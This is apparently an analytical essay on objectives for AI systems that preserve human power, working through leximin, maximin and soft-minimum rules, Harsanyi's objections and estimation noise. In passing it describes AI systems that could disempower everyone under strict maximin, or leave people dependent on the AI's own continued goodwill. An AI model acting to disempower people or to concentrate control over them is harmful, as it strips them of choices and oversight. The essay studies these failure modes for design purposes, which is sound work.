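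The measure's treatment of the AI system itself is more troubling. The calculation uses the system's own policy for its future behavior, rather than an average over goals it might have. If the system could block every one of Ana's options but will not, the measure shows no loss of power. An AI system could therefore score perfectly on everyone's power while everyone depended on its continued good behavior, which is very close to what people who worry about disempowerment want to avoid.

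Rawls listed domination as a separate reason for limiting inequality. He also worried that people at the bottom of a steep status hierarchy may come to see themselves as inferior. He suspected that the inequalities the difference principle allows might be too great for a stable society.

The rough equality he required for political power may be necessary for any power that people can use against each other, including power over the AI system itself. Parfit's levelling-down objection assumes that the loss at the top benefits nobody. That is plausible for eyesight, but if Chloe can use her 9 bits to control Ana, reducing Chloe to 6 may benefit Ana.

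## Which assumptions lead to leximin, and which to a softer rule?

Economists often choose among aggregation rules by writing down simple requirements, or axioms, and proving which rules satisfy all of them. Anyone who rejects the resulting rule must therefore reject at least one axiom. In the 1970s several economists proved theorems of this kind for leximin. They meant the numbers in their theorems to represent wellbeing, but d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that the numbers could just as well describe people's sets of opportunities. The theorems therefore apply to power too, as long as it makes sense to compare one person's power with another's.

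### The axioms behind leximin

Four axioms do most of the work. In the examples, (2, 6) means that Ana has 2 bits of power and Ben has 6.

- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who has which amount of power. (2, 6) ranks the same as (6, 2).
- Strong Pareto: an outcome is better if somebody has more power and nobody has less. (2, 6) ranks above (2, 5).
- Separability: people who have the same power in both outcomes don't affect the ranking. If (3, 4) ranks above (2, 6) when a third person, Chloe, has 1 bit either way, it must also rank above (2, 6) when she has 9 bits either way.
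- Hammond equity, which the economist Peter Hammond proposed: suppose two people's interests conflict, nobody else's power changes, and the same person is the less powerful of the two in both outcomes. That person's interest then decides the ranking. (3, 4) ranks above (2, 6), and so does (2.01, 4), although Ana gains only a hundredth of a bit and Ben loses 2 bits.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, showed that leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and a strict form of Hammond equity. (They also assume that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people fare in those two.) They don't need separability as an extra axiom, because Hammond equity already ignores people whom the choice does not affect.

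To see how the axioms combine, suppose Ana and Ben have power levels (2, 9) in one outcome and (4, 3) in another. Hammond equity does not apply directly, because Ana has less power than Ben in the first outcome and more in the second. But anonymity ranks (4, 3) equal to (3, 4), which swaps their power levels. Ana has less power than Ben in both (3, 4) and (2, 9), so Hammond equity ranks (3, 4) above (2, 9). Therefore (4, 3) also ranks above (2, 9), as leximin requires.

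Maximin fails strong Pareto because of the ties described in the introduction. It also fails separability. If Chloe has 9 bits either way, maximin ranks (3, 4) above (2, 6), but if she has 1 bit either way, it ranks them equally. Ana's claim to the extra bit stops counting because Chloe has less than she does, even though the choice doesn't affect Chloe.

### From two people to a billion

Hammond equity covers only conflicts between two people, but Sen (1976), in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, showed how it turns into a much stronger requirement. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe start with 1, 5 and 8 bits.

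1. A first change raises Ana to 1.5 bits and lowers Ben to 4. Chloe's power stays the same, so Hammond equity ranks this as an improvement.
2. A second change raises Ana to 2 bits and lowers Chloe to 7. Ben's power stays the same, so this is an improvement too.

The two changes together take the group from (1, 5, 8) to (2, 4, 7). Any consistent ranking must count that as an improvement, even though two people each lose a bit and only one gains a bit. There can be any number of steps. With a million other people, each step could take a whole bit from one of them and give Ana a millionth of a bit.

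Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved more generally that if a rule can handle any pattern of interests and settles every two-person conflict equitably in some sense, it must be equitable in the same sense for groups of any size. One can read this as support for leximin, since leximin then follows from judgments about simple cases. Sen read it more as a warning. He found it fairly reasonable to put the worse-off of two people first, at least when nobody can tell how much each stands to gain or lose. But he doubted that letting one person's interest override everyone else's could "really make sense in a billion-person community".

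Sen's warning seems right, and there are two ways to address it. We can give up separability, so that who wins a conflict between two people can depend on how many others there are and how they fare. Or we can keep separability and drop the assumption that the worse-off person wins however little they gain. Heitzig and Potham do the second.

### Comparing levels and comparing gains

Leximin requires only knowing who has more power than whom. Suppose the choice is between (4, 4) and (1, 6), measured in bits. (4, 4) ranks higher under both leximin and the sum, which is 8 against 7. If we count certain options instead of bits, the outcomes become (16, 16) and (2, 64). The first still ranks higher under leximin, because converting bits into options never changes who has more, but it now has the lower sum, 32 against 66. So anyone who adds up power has to decide what counts as an equal gain for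 two people.

Unlike the sum, however, leximin needs everyone's scale to have the same starting point. Suppose Ana and Ben have (2, 6) bits of power in one outcome and (3, 4) in another. An AI system's list of goals then splits every goal that matters to Ana into eight versions, and she can attain whichever version she picks. Her measured power rises by 3 bits in every outcome, although nothing in her life has changed. The outcomes are now (5, 6) and (6, 4). The sum favors the first outcome before and after. Leximin switches from the second outcome to the first, because the lowest measured power is now Ben's 4 bits in the second outcome.

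d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, retells an old example of the same kind of trouble. Two voters disagree about which of two candidates should win, and someone suggests measuring the strength of their preferences by asking them to rank 98 other people as well. One voter places all 98 between the two candidates. The other cares about a single issue and sorts everybody into "for" and "against". Counting steps, the first voter's preference is 99 times as strong, but that voter may simply draw more distinctions. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can divide some goals much more finely than others, and as a possible remedy they suggest treating each possible state of the world as one goal. Using the same list for everyone would help too, though it could still draw finer distinctions among the things some people care about. For a worst-off-first objective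 this is a serious problem, since an error of this kind can change who counts as worst-off.

d'Aspremont and Gevers found that the choice between leximin and the sum can depend entirely on which comparisons are possible. Their theorem for the sum assumes anonymity, strong Pareto and the ability to compare gains but not levels. If only levels are comparable, then anonymity, strong Pareto and separability leave just two rules: leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which gives absolute priority to the most powerful. A very weak fairness axiom, which says only that the rule must not be leximax, then leaves leximin.

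There are only two because levels alone don show how large a gain is. They can't distinguish a conflict in which Ana gains 5 bits and Ben loses 1 from one in which Ana gains a hundredth of a bit and Ben loses 5, so a rule that favors Ana in one must favor her in the other.

This is an elegant argument for leximin, but it doesn't apply well to power measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of certain options, so the sizes of people's gains are comparable if their lists of goals are comparable. A rule that ignores those sizes discards information. Sen thought that priority for the worse-off was much more persuasive when nobody could compare gains. But being able to add numbers doesn't oblige anyone to rank outcomes by the total. Sen imagined someone who rates the positions in one society at 0 and 10 and those in another at 2 and 5, and who still recommends the second society despite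 its lower total. Hammond equity therefore needs a moral defense when power is measured in bits, because a lack of information about gains can no longer justify it.

### Leximin has no formula

An AI system that works by maximizing a number would need a function that gives every list of powers a score, with higher scores for better lists. No continuous function can do this for leximin. (The value of a continuous function changes only slightly if the powers change only slightly.)

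Leximin ranks (2 + ε, 3) above (2, 9) for every positive ε, however small, so a continuous function that represents leximin must give (2 + ε, 3) the higher score. As ε shrinks to zero, the score of (2 + ε, 3) approaches the score of (2, 3), which therefore cannot be below the score of (2, 9). But leximin ranks (2, 9) above (2, 3), so the function ranks this pair incorrectly.

Functions that jump can't represent leximin either, if power can take any value on a continuous scale. For every level *x*, leximin ranks (*x*, *x* + 2) above (*x*, *x* + 1), so there must be a gap between their scores. Gaps for different levels cannot overlap, and each contains at least one fraction. There are more levels than fractions, so there cannot be a separate gap for every level. The argument fails if the system rounds power, for example to two decimal places.

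Someone who finds it unreasonable that a billionth of a bit for Ana can outweigh 6 bits for Ben also has a moral reason to want a continuous rule, whether or not a computer has to maximize it.

### From single goals to individual power

Heitzig and Potham build their alternative in stages, starting with a person's capability to attain a single goal, *C*. If the goal is already fulfilled, *C* = 1. If the world has reached a final state without fulfilling it, *C* = 0. In all other cases,

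*C* now = γ × expected *C* one step later,

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The expectation assumes that the person pursues this goal. If γ = 0.99 and the person is sure to attain the goal in exactly ten steps, *C* = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. With only an even chance of attaining it then, *C* ≈ 0.45. Their axioms for *C* allow a whole family of formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say openly that they picked the simplest one for practical reasons.

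With *g* running over all of a person's possible goals, the measure of individual human power from the introduction is

*I*ₕ = log₂ Σ_g *C*_g^ζ.

Suppose Ana has three possible goals: keeping her present home, which she already has (*C* = 1); moving to another city, which she is sure to manage in ten steps (0.90); and getting a place on a course, which she has a 50% chance of doing in ten steps (0.45). With ζ = 2, the sum is about 1 + 0.82 + 0.20 = 2.02, so Ana has about 1.02 bits of power, roughly what two certain goals would give her.

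Three of the axioms for individual power determine most of this formula. The first is that discounting all of a person's capabilities by the same factor should not change which of two situations gives them more power. This leads to raising each *C* to a fixed exponent. The second is that power increases when an easy goal becomes more attainable and a harder goal becomes less attainable by the same amount, which requires ζ > 1. The third is that power from independent parts of life adds up, which produces the logarithm.

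The choice of ζ = 2 is less secure. If one of *k* outcomes will happen at random and the person cannot influence which, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*. With ζ = 2 this is −log₂ *k*, the negative of what a person with complete control would have. Heitzig and Potham find this symmetry appealing, but it depends on negative power, which their 2026 version no longer allows.

### Nine axioms for a group

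Heitzig and Potham chose a soft minimum in 2025 because it had the properties they wanted, and in 2026 they derived it from axioms. They write *P* for everyone's aggregate power at one moment, and leave time and uncertainty to further axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P0 | *P* depends only on people's individual powers. |
| P1 | It does not matter who has which amount of power. |
| P2 | *P* changes continuously with each person's power, and rises if one person gains power and nobody loses any. |
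| P3 | A person with the same power in two outcomes does not affect which one ranks higher. |
| P4 | Adding a person with unlimited power does not change *P*. |
| P5 | Discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor does not change the ranking. |
| P6 | Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises *P*, if it doesn't reverse their order. |
| P7 | No gain to one other, equally powerful person can make up for certain losses. |
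| P8 | If there is only one person, *P* for independent parts of life adds up. |

P2 excludes both maximin and leximin. Maximin is not strictly increasing, since the minimum stays at 2 when Ben's gain turns (2, 2) into (2, 6), and leximin is not continuous. Otherwise the list resembles the axioms for leximin: P1 is anonymity, P3 is separability, and the second half of P2 is strong Pareto. The crucial difference is that Heitzig and Potham require continuity where the older theorem requires Hammond equity.

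P0 to P4 imply that one can rank outcomes by applying some increasing function *f* to each person's power and adding the results. P5 then restricts *f* severely. Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor takes the same number of bits from everyone, and this must not change any ranking. Only three kinds of function pass the test:

- a straight line, which gives the plain sum of bits
- a growing exponential, which favors people who already have a lot of power
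- a negative exponential that rises toward zero, −2^(−ξ*I*), which favors people who have little

Heitzig and Potham use either P6 or P7 to select the last of these. In fact P4 is already enough, because with either of the other functions a person with unlimited power would swamp the total instead of leaving it unchanged. P8 adds a logarithm, which changes the units but not the ranking. The result is

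*P* = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξ*I*ₕ).

Each person's term in this sum is the penalty 1/*k*^ξ from the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, with the inequality-aversion parameter ξ as the exponent. (Heitzig and Potham also calculate how large ξ must be to protect a person's last bit of choice.)

As written, P5 never applies. Every state of the world has to fulfil at least one possible goal, so at least one of each person's capabilities always equals 1, which makes it impossible to discount all of them at once. The matching axiom for individual power has the same problem. The simplest repair is to assume directly that taking the same number of bits from everyone leaves the ranking unchanged.

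That assumption is easier to question. It means that if (2, 2) ranks above (1, 4), then (22, 22) must rank above (21, 24). People have between 2 and 16 options in the first comparison, and at least 2 million in the second. The soft minimum gives the less powerful the same priority even when everyone has much more power, so the earlier doubt about leximin, that people with 20 bits may have no strong claim to more, applies to it too.

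### Turning up the inequality aversion

The soft minimum belongs to a family that also contains the sum and the minimum. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) describes this family as the power means. To calculate a power mean, one raises each value to an exponent *p*, averages the results and raises that average to 1/*p*. If the values are people's numbers of options, the soft minimum ranks outcomes for a fixed group exactly as the power mean with *p* = −ξ does. The table below applies several members of the family to policies A and C from the introduction.

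| Average number of options | Exponent *p* | A (2, 64, 512) | C (4, 8, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 192.7 | 5.3 |
| Geometric mean (same ranking as the sum of bits) | 0 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Soft minimum, ξ = 1 | −1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Soft minimum, ξ = 2 | −2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 2 | 4 |

Cousins also points out that getting from the transfer axiom, P6, to the minimum requires approving transfers however much is lost on the way. P6 only covers transfers in which the recipient gains as much as the giver loses, which isn't enough to give the worst-off strict priority. Under the soft minimum, the acceptable loss is limited. If Ana has 2 bits and Ben has 6, a very small gain for Ana is worth 2^(4ξ) times as much as an equal gain for Ben. That is 256 times as much with ξ = 2 and 16 times with ξ = 1, in which case a small transfer is worthwhile as long as at least a sixteenth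 of it arrives.

As ξ grows, *P*/ξ approaches the lowest individual power. To see why, let *m* be the lowest power among *n* people. The total penalty is at least 2^(−ξ*m*), which is the worst-off person's share, and at most *n* times that, because nobody else has a larger penalty. Taking logarithms gives

*m* − (log₂ *n*)/ξ ≤ *P*/ξ ≤ *m*,

and the left side approaches *m*. For two people with 1 and 3 bits, *P*/ξ is about 0.68 with ξ = 1, 0.96 with ξ = 2 and 0.999 with ξ = 4.

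The ranking approaches leximin, and not merely maximin, because the penalties of people further up the list never disappear completely. Suppose two sorted lists agree up to some rank, and at the next rank the first list is higher by *d* bits. The shared entries add the same penalties to both totals, so they cancel. Let *y* be the second list's power at the rank where the lists differ. The second list has a remaining penalty of at least 2^(−ξ*y*). The first list has at most *n* remaining people, each with a penalty of at most 2^(−ξ(*y* + *d*)). The first list therefore wins, as it does under leximin, whenever

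ξ ≥ (log₂ *n*)/*d*.

Leximin prefers (2, 5, 5, 5) to (2, 4, 9, 9) because the lists first differ in second place, where 5 exceeds 4 by 1 bit. With four people and a 1-bit gap, the soft minimum must rank them the same way once ξ is at least log₂ 4 = 2.

| ξ | Penalty for (2, 5, 5, 5) | Penalty for (2, 4, 9, 9) | Soft minimum prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.316 | (2, 4, 9, 9) |
| 2 | 0.0654 | 0.0664 | (2, 5, 5, 5) |

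The switch happens at about ξ = 1.57. The formula's value is always large enough, but often larger than necessary.

Economists knew of this limit long before anyone applied it to human power. *Extreme inequality aversion without separability* credits the formal result to three writers, including Hammond (1975) in *A note on extreme inequality aversion*. The former paper also shows that, without separability, extreme inequality aversion leads to a wider class of rules that put the worst-off first, of which leximin is only one.

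No single value of ξ reproduces leximin for every pair of lists, because the gap *d* can be arbitrarily small. If an AI system rounded everyone's power to a hundredth of a bit, the smallest possible gap would be 0.01 bits, and matching leximin exactly for 8 billion people would require a ξ of about 3,300. With ξ = 1, the setting Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025, the formula is guaranteed to agree with leximin only when the gap is at least 33 bits, or a factor of about 8 billion in the number of options. The soft minimum can be close to leximin for a household, but for all of humanity the same setting allows small gains to very many people to outweigh a large loss to the person with the least power.

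## How much can one person's situation cost everyone else?

A rule that puts the least powerful person first can require large losses for everyone else in exchange for a trivial gain to that person. Critics raised this objection to maximin soon after Rawls published his theory, and it applies equally to leximin.

### Harsanyi's patients and students

Harsanyi made the objection with small imaginary societies. In one, a doctor has two patients critically ill with pneumonia but only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the other patient would benefit far more.

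Another society has a surplus that it can spend on only one of two people. It can teach higher mathematics to someone with an exceptional gift for it, or train someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces. The difference principle favors the training. In a larger version, a society could slightly improve one disabled person's condition with an extremely expensive treatment, but only by denying some of its most talented members a higher education. Harsanyi pointed out that the difference principle requires the treatment no matter how many people lose their education.

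The medical case is less damaging if we measure the power that results from each choice. Suppose a patient who dies has 0 bits of power, the healthy patient would have 10 after recovering, and the cancer patient would have 3. Someone ends up with 0 bits either way, so maximin ranks the choices equally and leximin favors giving the drug to the healthy patient, as Harsanyi wanted. The cancer patient comes first only if we judge who is worse off by their power before treatment.

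The education case gives the same result when restated in terms of power. Suppose the training would raise the disabled person's power from 2 bits to 2.01, or from 4 certain options to about 4.03. Learning mathematics would raise the student's power from 9 bits to 12, or from 512 options to 4,096. Maximin and leximin both choose the training, and would do so even if a million students lost their education as a result.

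Leximin's tie-breaking doesn't help here because there is no tie. If the training had no effect at all, leximin would switch to the student. Hun Chung of Waseda University objects to such jumps because they violate Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike, according to the university's summary of his work, *Would helping only the least advantaged benefit society as a whole?* (2022).

Rawls had defended priority for the worst-off with Kant's principle of treating people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replied that treating someone as a means normally refers to using their body or abilities for other people's purposes, not to withholding resources to which they had no prior claim. He added that if withholding resources did count, denying the student something important for the sake of something trivial would be a worse violation. This seems right about a surplus that belongs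 to nobody, but it is less clear what follows when an AI system would have to take away options that people already have.

Harsanyi accepted that his theory and Rawls's would give similar advice in most everyday situations. But an AI system that compares a huge number of policies is more likely to find policies that only Rawls's theory would favor, and a strict rule would make it choose them.

### What a soft minimum protects

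A soft minimum limits these sacrifices. With ξ = 1, the training lowers the total penalty by about 0.00173 and the mathematics lowers it by about 0.00171 per student, so the training narrowly outweighs the mathematics for one student but not for two. With ξ = 2, it takes 230 students to outweigh the training.

The same parameter determines how well the rule protects a person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gains to *k* others who start with 1 bit each can make up for it when

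*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

Before the change, all *k* + 1 people have 1 bit, so the total penalty is (*k* + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterward, the person with 0 bits has a penalty of 1, and the others still have some positive penalty however powerful they become, so the total is more than 1. The total therefore rises if it was no more than 1 at the start, which gives the condition above.

With ξ = 1, *k* is 1. With ξ = 10 it is 1,023, and with ξ = 33 it is about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Heitzig and Potham concede that this much inequality aversion might seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

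But if ξ were set to 33 to protect everyone's last choice, Harsanyi's objection would apply again. Suppose Ana has 2 bits, 8 billion other people have 9 each, and a policy would raise Ana to 2.01 and lower each of the others to 3.1. With ξ = 33, the soft minimum favors this policy, which would give Ana a hundredth of a bit and cut everyone else from 512 options to fewer than 9.

Such a high setting is rarely necessary, because Heitzig and Potham's result covers the case in which the others have very little power themselves. If the others start with *w* bits instead of 1, the same proof gives

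*k* × 2^(−ξ*w*) ≤ 1 − 2^(−ξ).

The table shows the largest number of other people whose gains, however great, cannot make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0.

| ξ | Others start with 1 bit | 5 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 512 |
| 2 | 3 | 768 | 786,432 |
| 4 | 15 | 983,040 | about 1 trillion |

Even ξ = 1 gives strong protection when the others are powerful, because they have little penalty left to remove. If everyone else has 10 bits of power, a ξ of about 3.4 protects one person's last choice against gains to all of humanity.

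This protection takes options away from other people when the AI system restores someone's last choice instead of preserving it. With ξ = 1, raising Ana from 0 bits to 1 justifies cutting 16 people from 10 bits to 5, or from 1,024 options to 32. With ξ = 4, it justifies the same cut for about 983,000 people. Many people would accept the first trade but object to the second, although Ana's gain is real in both.

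Another way to limit the sacrifice is to mix the minimum with the average, as in one family of rules that Cousins describes. Suppose each counts for half. In the introduction's example, raising one person from 2 bits to 2.1 means lowering almost a million others from 9 to 2.1. The mixed score falls from about 5.5 to 2.1, so the rule rejects the policy. But a gain of 0.1 bits for the lowest person would still justify a loss of almost 0.1 bits for each of the others, or nearly 100,000 bits in total, and that total grows with the population.

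### Chasing a measurement error

So far we have assumed that the AI system has exact values for everyone's power. In practice it would have to estimate them, and the lowest estimate is likely to be much too low.

Suppose 1,000 people all have exactly 10 bits, and the system's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The average estimate will be about right, but the lowest of the 1,000 will on average be about 3.2 bits too low. That puts one person at 6.8 bits, or about 110 options instead of 1,024. Under a strict worst-off-first objective, the system will sacrifice other people's power to help this person, who is no worse off than anyone else. With a million people, the lowest estimate will on average be about 4.9 bits too low.

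Errors can also hide a person who actually has less power. If one of the 1,000 has 9 bits and the rest have 10, that person will have the lowest estimate less than 2% of the time. If that person has only 5 bits, this rises to about 95%. Noise is therefore most likely to misidentify the worst-off person when people's powers are close together, which is also when finding that person matters least.

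Noise can distort the choice of policy too. Suppose everyone would have 10 bits under one policy, but the system's estimates of this have a standard deviation of 1 bit. Under a second policy, everyone would have 9 bits, and the standard deviation is half a bit. The lowest estimate will average about 6.8 bits for the first policy and 7.4 for the second. Maximin would therefore usually choose the second policy because its estimates are less noisy, even though it leaves everyone with half as many options.

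Averaging over groups reduces the error. If the system divides the 1,000 people into ten groups of 100 and compares the group averages, the lowest average will typically be only about 0.15 bits too low. This works only if the errors are independent. If a model underestimates everyone who speaks a certain language, it will still do so after averaging. Averaging also hides a large loss to one person. If one member of a group falls from 10 bits to 0, the group's average drops by only a tenth of a bit, which is no larger than the typical error in that average.

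A soft minimum reduces the problem without putting people in groups. To compare it with the minimum, we can convert the average penalty back into bits. With ξ = 1 and the same errors, the result is only about 0.35 bits too low. A person with an estimate of 6.8 bits gets about nine times as much weight as one with an estimate of 10, but still less than 1% of the total weight. The soft minimum would also usually choose correctly between the two policies above. Raising ξ makes it more sensitive to errors, and at very high values it is nearly as sensitive as the minimum.

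Heitzig and Potham add another safeguard, which they call soft maximization. Their AI system chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. At one setting, an action that scores 1 bit higher is twice as likely. They intend this to limit the damage from actions that seem empowering only because the model is wrong or the measure misses something. The randomness makes the system act on an error less consistently, but it doesn't correct a mistaken estimate of who is worst off.

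### Would the extreme cases arise?

Rawls's reply that maximin is not meant for small-scale cases has more force because his least advantaged are a large group. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) suggests two rough definitions of this group: everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. Under either definition, one person's bad luck would hardly affect the result.

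Rawls assumes, for simplicity, that everyone's needs and abilities are within a normal range, which excludes cancer patients and disabled people. An AI system that serves the public could not exclude them, because they may have the least power.

Rawls has a better answer to the education case. He allows a school system to give more attention to gifted students if this improves the long-term prospects of the least favored. A mathematician's work might eventually do more for the disabled person than learning to tie shoelaces would. Harsanyi's example excludes this possibility by counting only the satisfaction each person would get from the education.

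Looking only at groups can miss one person's loss of power. Rawls discusses workers in an industry that free trade would harm. He considers free trade justified if it is best for the least advantaged as a group, though he would reduce the harm to these workers. That is a reasonable way to judge a trade policy, but a worst-off-first objective is attractive partly because it responds to a single person's loss.

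Rawls also expected different groups' interests to align more than the extreme cases suggest. He calls inequalities chain-connected if any advantage for the people at the top that helps those at the bottom also helps everyone in between. For example, if higher earnings for entrepreneurs benefit unskilled workers, they benefit semi-skilled workers too. He calls expectations close-knit if nobody's can change without changing everybody else's. He argues that if both conditions hold, everyone gains as society moves toward the arrangement the difference principle selects, as long as greater advantages at the top still help the least advantaged.

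Chung disputes even this. Suppose the share of the least advantaged goes from 4 to 3 and then to 5 as inequality grows. The difference principle selects the arrangement that gives them 5, but a society that moves toward it gradually must first make its poorest members worse off. Chung also shows that plain maximin's wasteful ties can still arise under Rawls's two conditions. Leximin would break the ties but wouldn't prevent the temporary loss.

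For the hypersensitivity objection, however, the bigger problem is that chain connection doesn't cover the moves that cause the trouble. It covers advantages at the top that help the people at the bottom. Harsanyi's objection concerns moves in which the top loses a lot and the bottom gains a little. Suppose Chloe has *t* bits of power, and her work affects Ana so that Ana has

3 − (*t* − 5)²/100 bits.

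Ana's power rises with Chloe's until Chloe has 5 bits, then slowly falls. If Chloe has 8 bits, Ana has 2.91. Leximin would cut Chloe from 8 bits to 5, or from 256 options to 32, to give Ana another 0.09 bits. With ξ = 1, the soft minimum would leave Chloe with a little over 7 bits and Ana with about 2.94.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. A smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak, so as Ana approaches hers, Chloe loses more and more for each bit Ana gains. An AI system that pursued leximin exactly would continue until Ana reached the peak. Hypersensitivity can therefore arise in ordinary cases as well as strange ones about shoelaces.

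Rawls expected that when the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will be some way to pass part of the gain on to the worse-off. That is plausible for money, which a government can tax and redistribute, but less plausible for health or skills. He also said that the difference principle does not depend on chain connection, and that the better-off should have no veto over benefits to the least favored.

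### The long run

The losses from helping the worst-off can also be smaller over time than they first appear. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which a planner can help only some members of a population at each step. Those who get help tend to gain welfare, and the rest tend to lose it. A "Rawlsian" planner helps the people with the lowest welfare, or those who would lose the most without help, while a "utilitarian" planner helps the people with the highest welfare, or those who would benefit the most right away.

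Wu and colleagues prove that the Rawlsian planner achieves at least as high an average growth rate in the long run, under three main assumptions:

- Better-off people gain at least as much from help as worse-off people do, and lose no more without it.
- The highest and lowest possible rates of gain and loss are the same for everyone.
- Help is effective enough that some policy has a chance of keeping everyone's welfare from ever falling below zero.

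Suppose that only one person in a group of four can get help at each step. The person helped gains between 7 and 9 units of welfare, and everyone else loses between 1 and 2. People who are better off gain more with help and lose less without it. The Rawlsian planner eventually makes everyone well-off, so at each step one person gains 9 and the other three lose 1 each, and average welfare grows by (9 − 3)/4 = 1.5. The utilitarian planner ends up helping the same person every time, who gains 9 while the other three lose 2 each, so average welfare grows by only (9 − 6)/4 = 0.75 per step.

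In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, the utilitarian policies did better at first, but the Rawlsian ones overtook them after a few hundred steps. Only the starting incomes came from real data, a US household survey, and the researchers chose the rates of gain and loss themselves. They also prove that the utilitarian planner does at least as well as the Rawlsian one when no policy can keep everyone from falling below zero.

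These results support worst-off-first rules less than they may seem to. The "utilitarian" planner is short-sighted, and a planner who wanted the highest long-run average could adopt the Rawlsian policy. A planner who picks people at random reaches the same long-run growth as the Rawlsian one, though more slowly in the simulation. The advantage comes from not neglecting the same people forever, which does not require putting the worst-off first.

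The assumptions also exclude Harsanyi's cases, because even the worst-off person gains a lot from help (at least 7 units each time in the example). The model therefore can't show what to do when help would achieve almost nothing or is impossible.

The result may not carry over to human power either. In the model, neglected people's welfare can fall without limit, but in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version nobody's power can fall below 0 bits. If welfare in the example also stopped falling at zero, three of the four people would eventually reach zero and stay there under the utilitarian planner. Average welfare would then grow by 9/4 = 2.25 per step, more than the 1.5 under the Rawlsian planner.

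## What if the least powerful person cannot be helped?

Suppose a fourth person, Dan, is in an irreversible coma and has 0 bits of power whatever an AI system does. Nobody can have less than that under the measure that Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2026, so Dan always has the least power or ties for the least. Because of this floor effect, the lowest value stays at 0 no matter how much power everyone else has.

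| Policy | Dan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect everyone | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Favor Chloe | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Disempower everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strict maximin gives all three policies a score of 0. An AI system using it would have no reason to avoid the third, which takes away every choice the other three people have. One person in Dan's condition would have the same effect in a population of eight billion.

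Leximin breaks the tie with the second-lowest values, which are 5, 3 and 0, so it picks the first policy.

This only works if Dan's power is exactly the same under every policy. Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't guarantee that, because it also counts goals that come true without the person doing anything. Suppose the present state already fulfils one of Dan's possible goals, and two others each have a 50% chance of coming true on their own. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, the sum is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, which gives Dan about 0.6 bits. If the AI system makes both events certain, he has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A leximin system might therefore spend its time bringing about such events for Dan, who is unconscious, even if this leaves everyone else with less power. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this case. The older empowerment measure avoids the problem because Dan takes no actions.

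### How one constant drowns out everyone else

If Dan really is stuck at 0 bits, the soft minimum also ranks the three policies correctly. In *P* = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξ*I*ₕ), his penalty is 2⁰ = 1 for any ξ, and adding 1 to every total doesn't change which total is smallest. With ξ = 1, the totals are about 1.05, 1.14 and 4.

However, the differences between policies shrink. Heitzig and Potham don't calculate by how much, so the example below applies their formula to invented numbers. Suppose a better action reduces the other people's total penalty from 0.02 to 0.01.

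| | *P* before | *P* after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Dan | 5.644 | 6.644 | 1 bit |
| With Dan | −0.029 | −0.014 | 0.014 bits |

This matters because Heitzig and Potham's AI system picks each action with probability proportional to 2^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's score for long-term human power and β sets how strongly the system favors higher scores. In the simplest case, with one decision, no uncertainty about results and the other settings at 1, *Q* equals *P*. With β = 1 and no Dan, the system would take the better of two actions two-thirds of the time. With Dan, it would choose almost at random, taking the better action 50.2% of the time.

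Raising β to 70 would roughly restore the two-to-one preference. But in a household without anyone like Dan, a difference of 0.1 bits would then make one action 128 times as likely as another. That would undo the protection against mistaken scores that random choice is meant to provide.

If *S* is the other people's total penalty, a small improvement for them counts for only *S*/(1 + *S*) of what it would count without Dan. Dan hardly matters in a large population with a low ξ, because *S* is very large. With 8 billion people at 10 bits each and ξ = 1, *S* is about 7.8 million. But protecting one person's last choice against gains to all of humanity takes a ξ of about 3.4, which lowers *S* to about 0.47. One person like Dan would then cut the system's sensitivity to small improvements for the others to about a third, and a thousand would cut it to about one two-thousandth. A high ξ both protects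 the last choice and reduces this sensitivity because it makes the penalty at 0 bits larger than everyone else's combined.

When results are uncertain, Dan's presence can even change the ranking of actions and make the system less careful with other people's power. Suppose Heitzig and Potham's uncertainty-aversion parameter is 2, so the system prefers the action with the lower average squared total penalty. A safe action gives the others a penalty of 0.1, and a gamble gives them 0.01 or 0.18 with equal probability. Without Dan, the averages are 0.010 for the safe action and 0.016 for the gamble, so the system chooses the safe action. Dan adds a penalty of 1 in every case, which changes the averages to 1.210 and 1.206, so the system chooses the gamble.

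### Tiny gains at enormous cost

"Irreversible" usually means irreversible with current medicine, and an AI system might be able to do medical research. Suppose a research program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of waking Dan and giving him 1,024 new options. Because the formula squares each chance, the program raises his power by only about 0.0015 bits. Leximin still requires the program, however much power other people lose, provided nobody else falls to 0.

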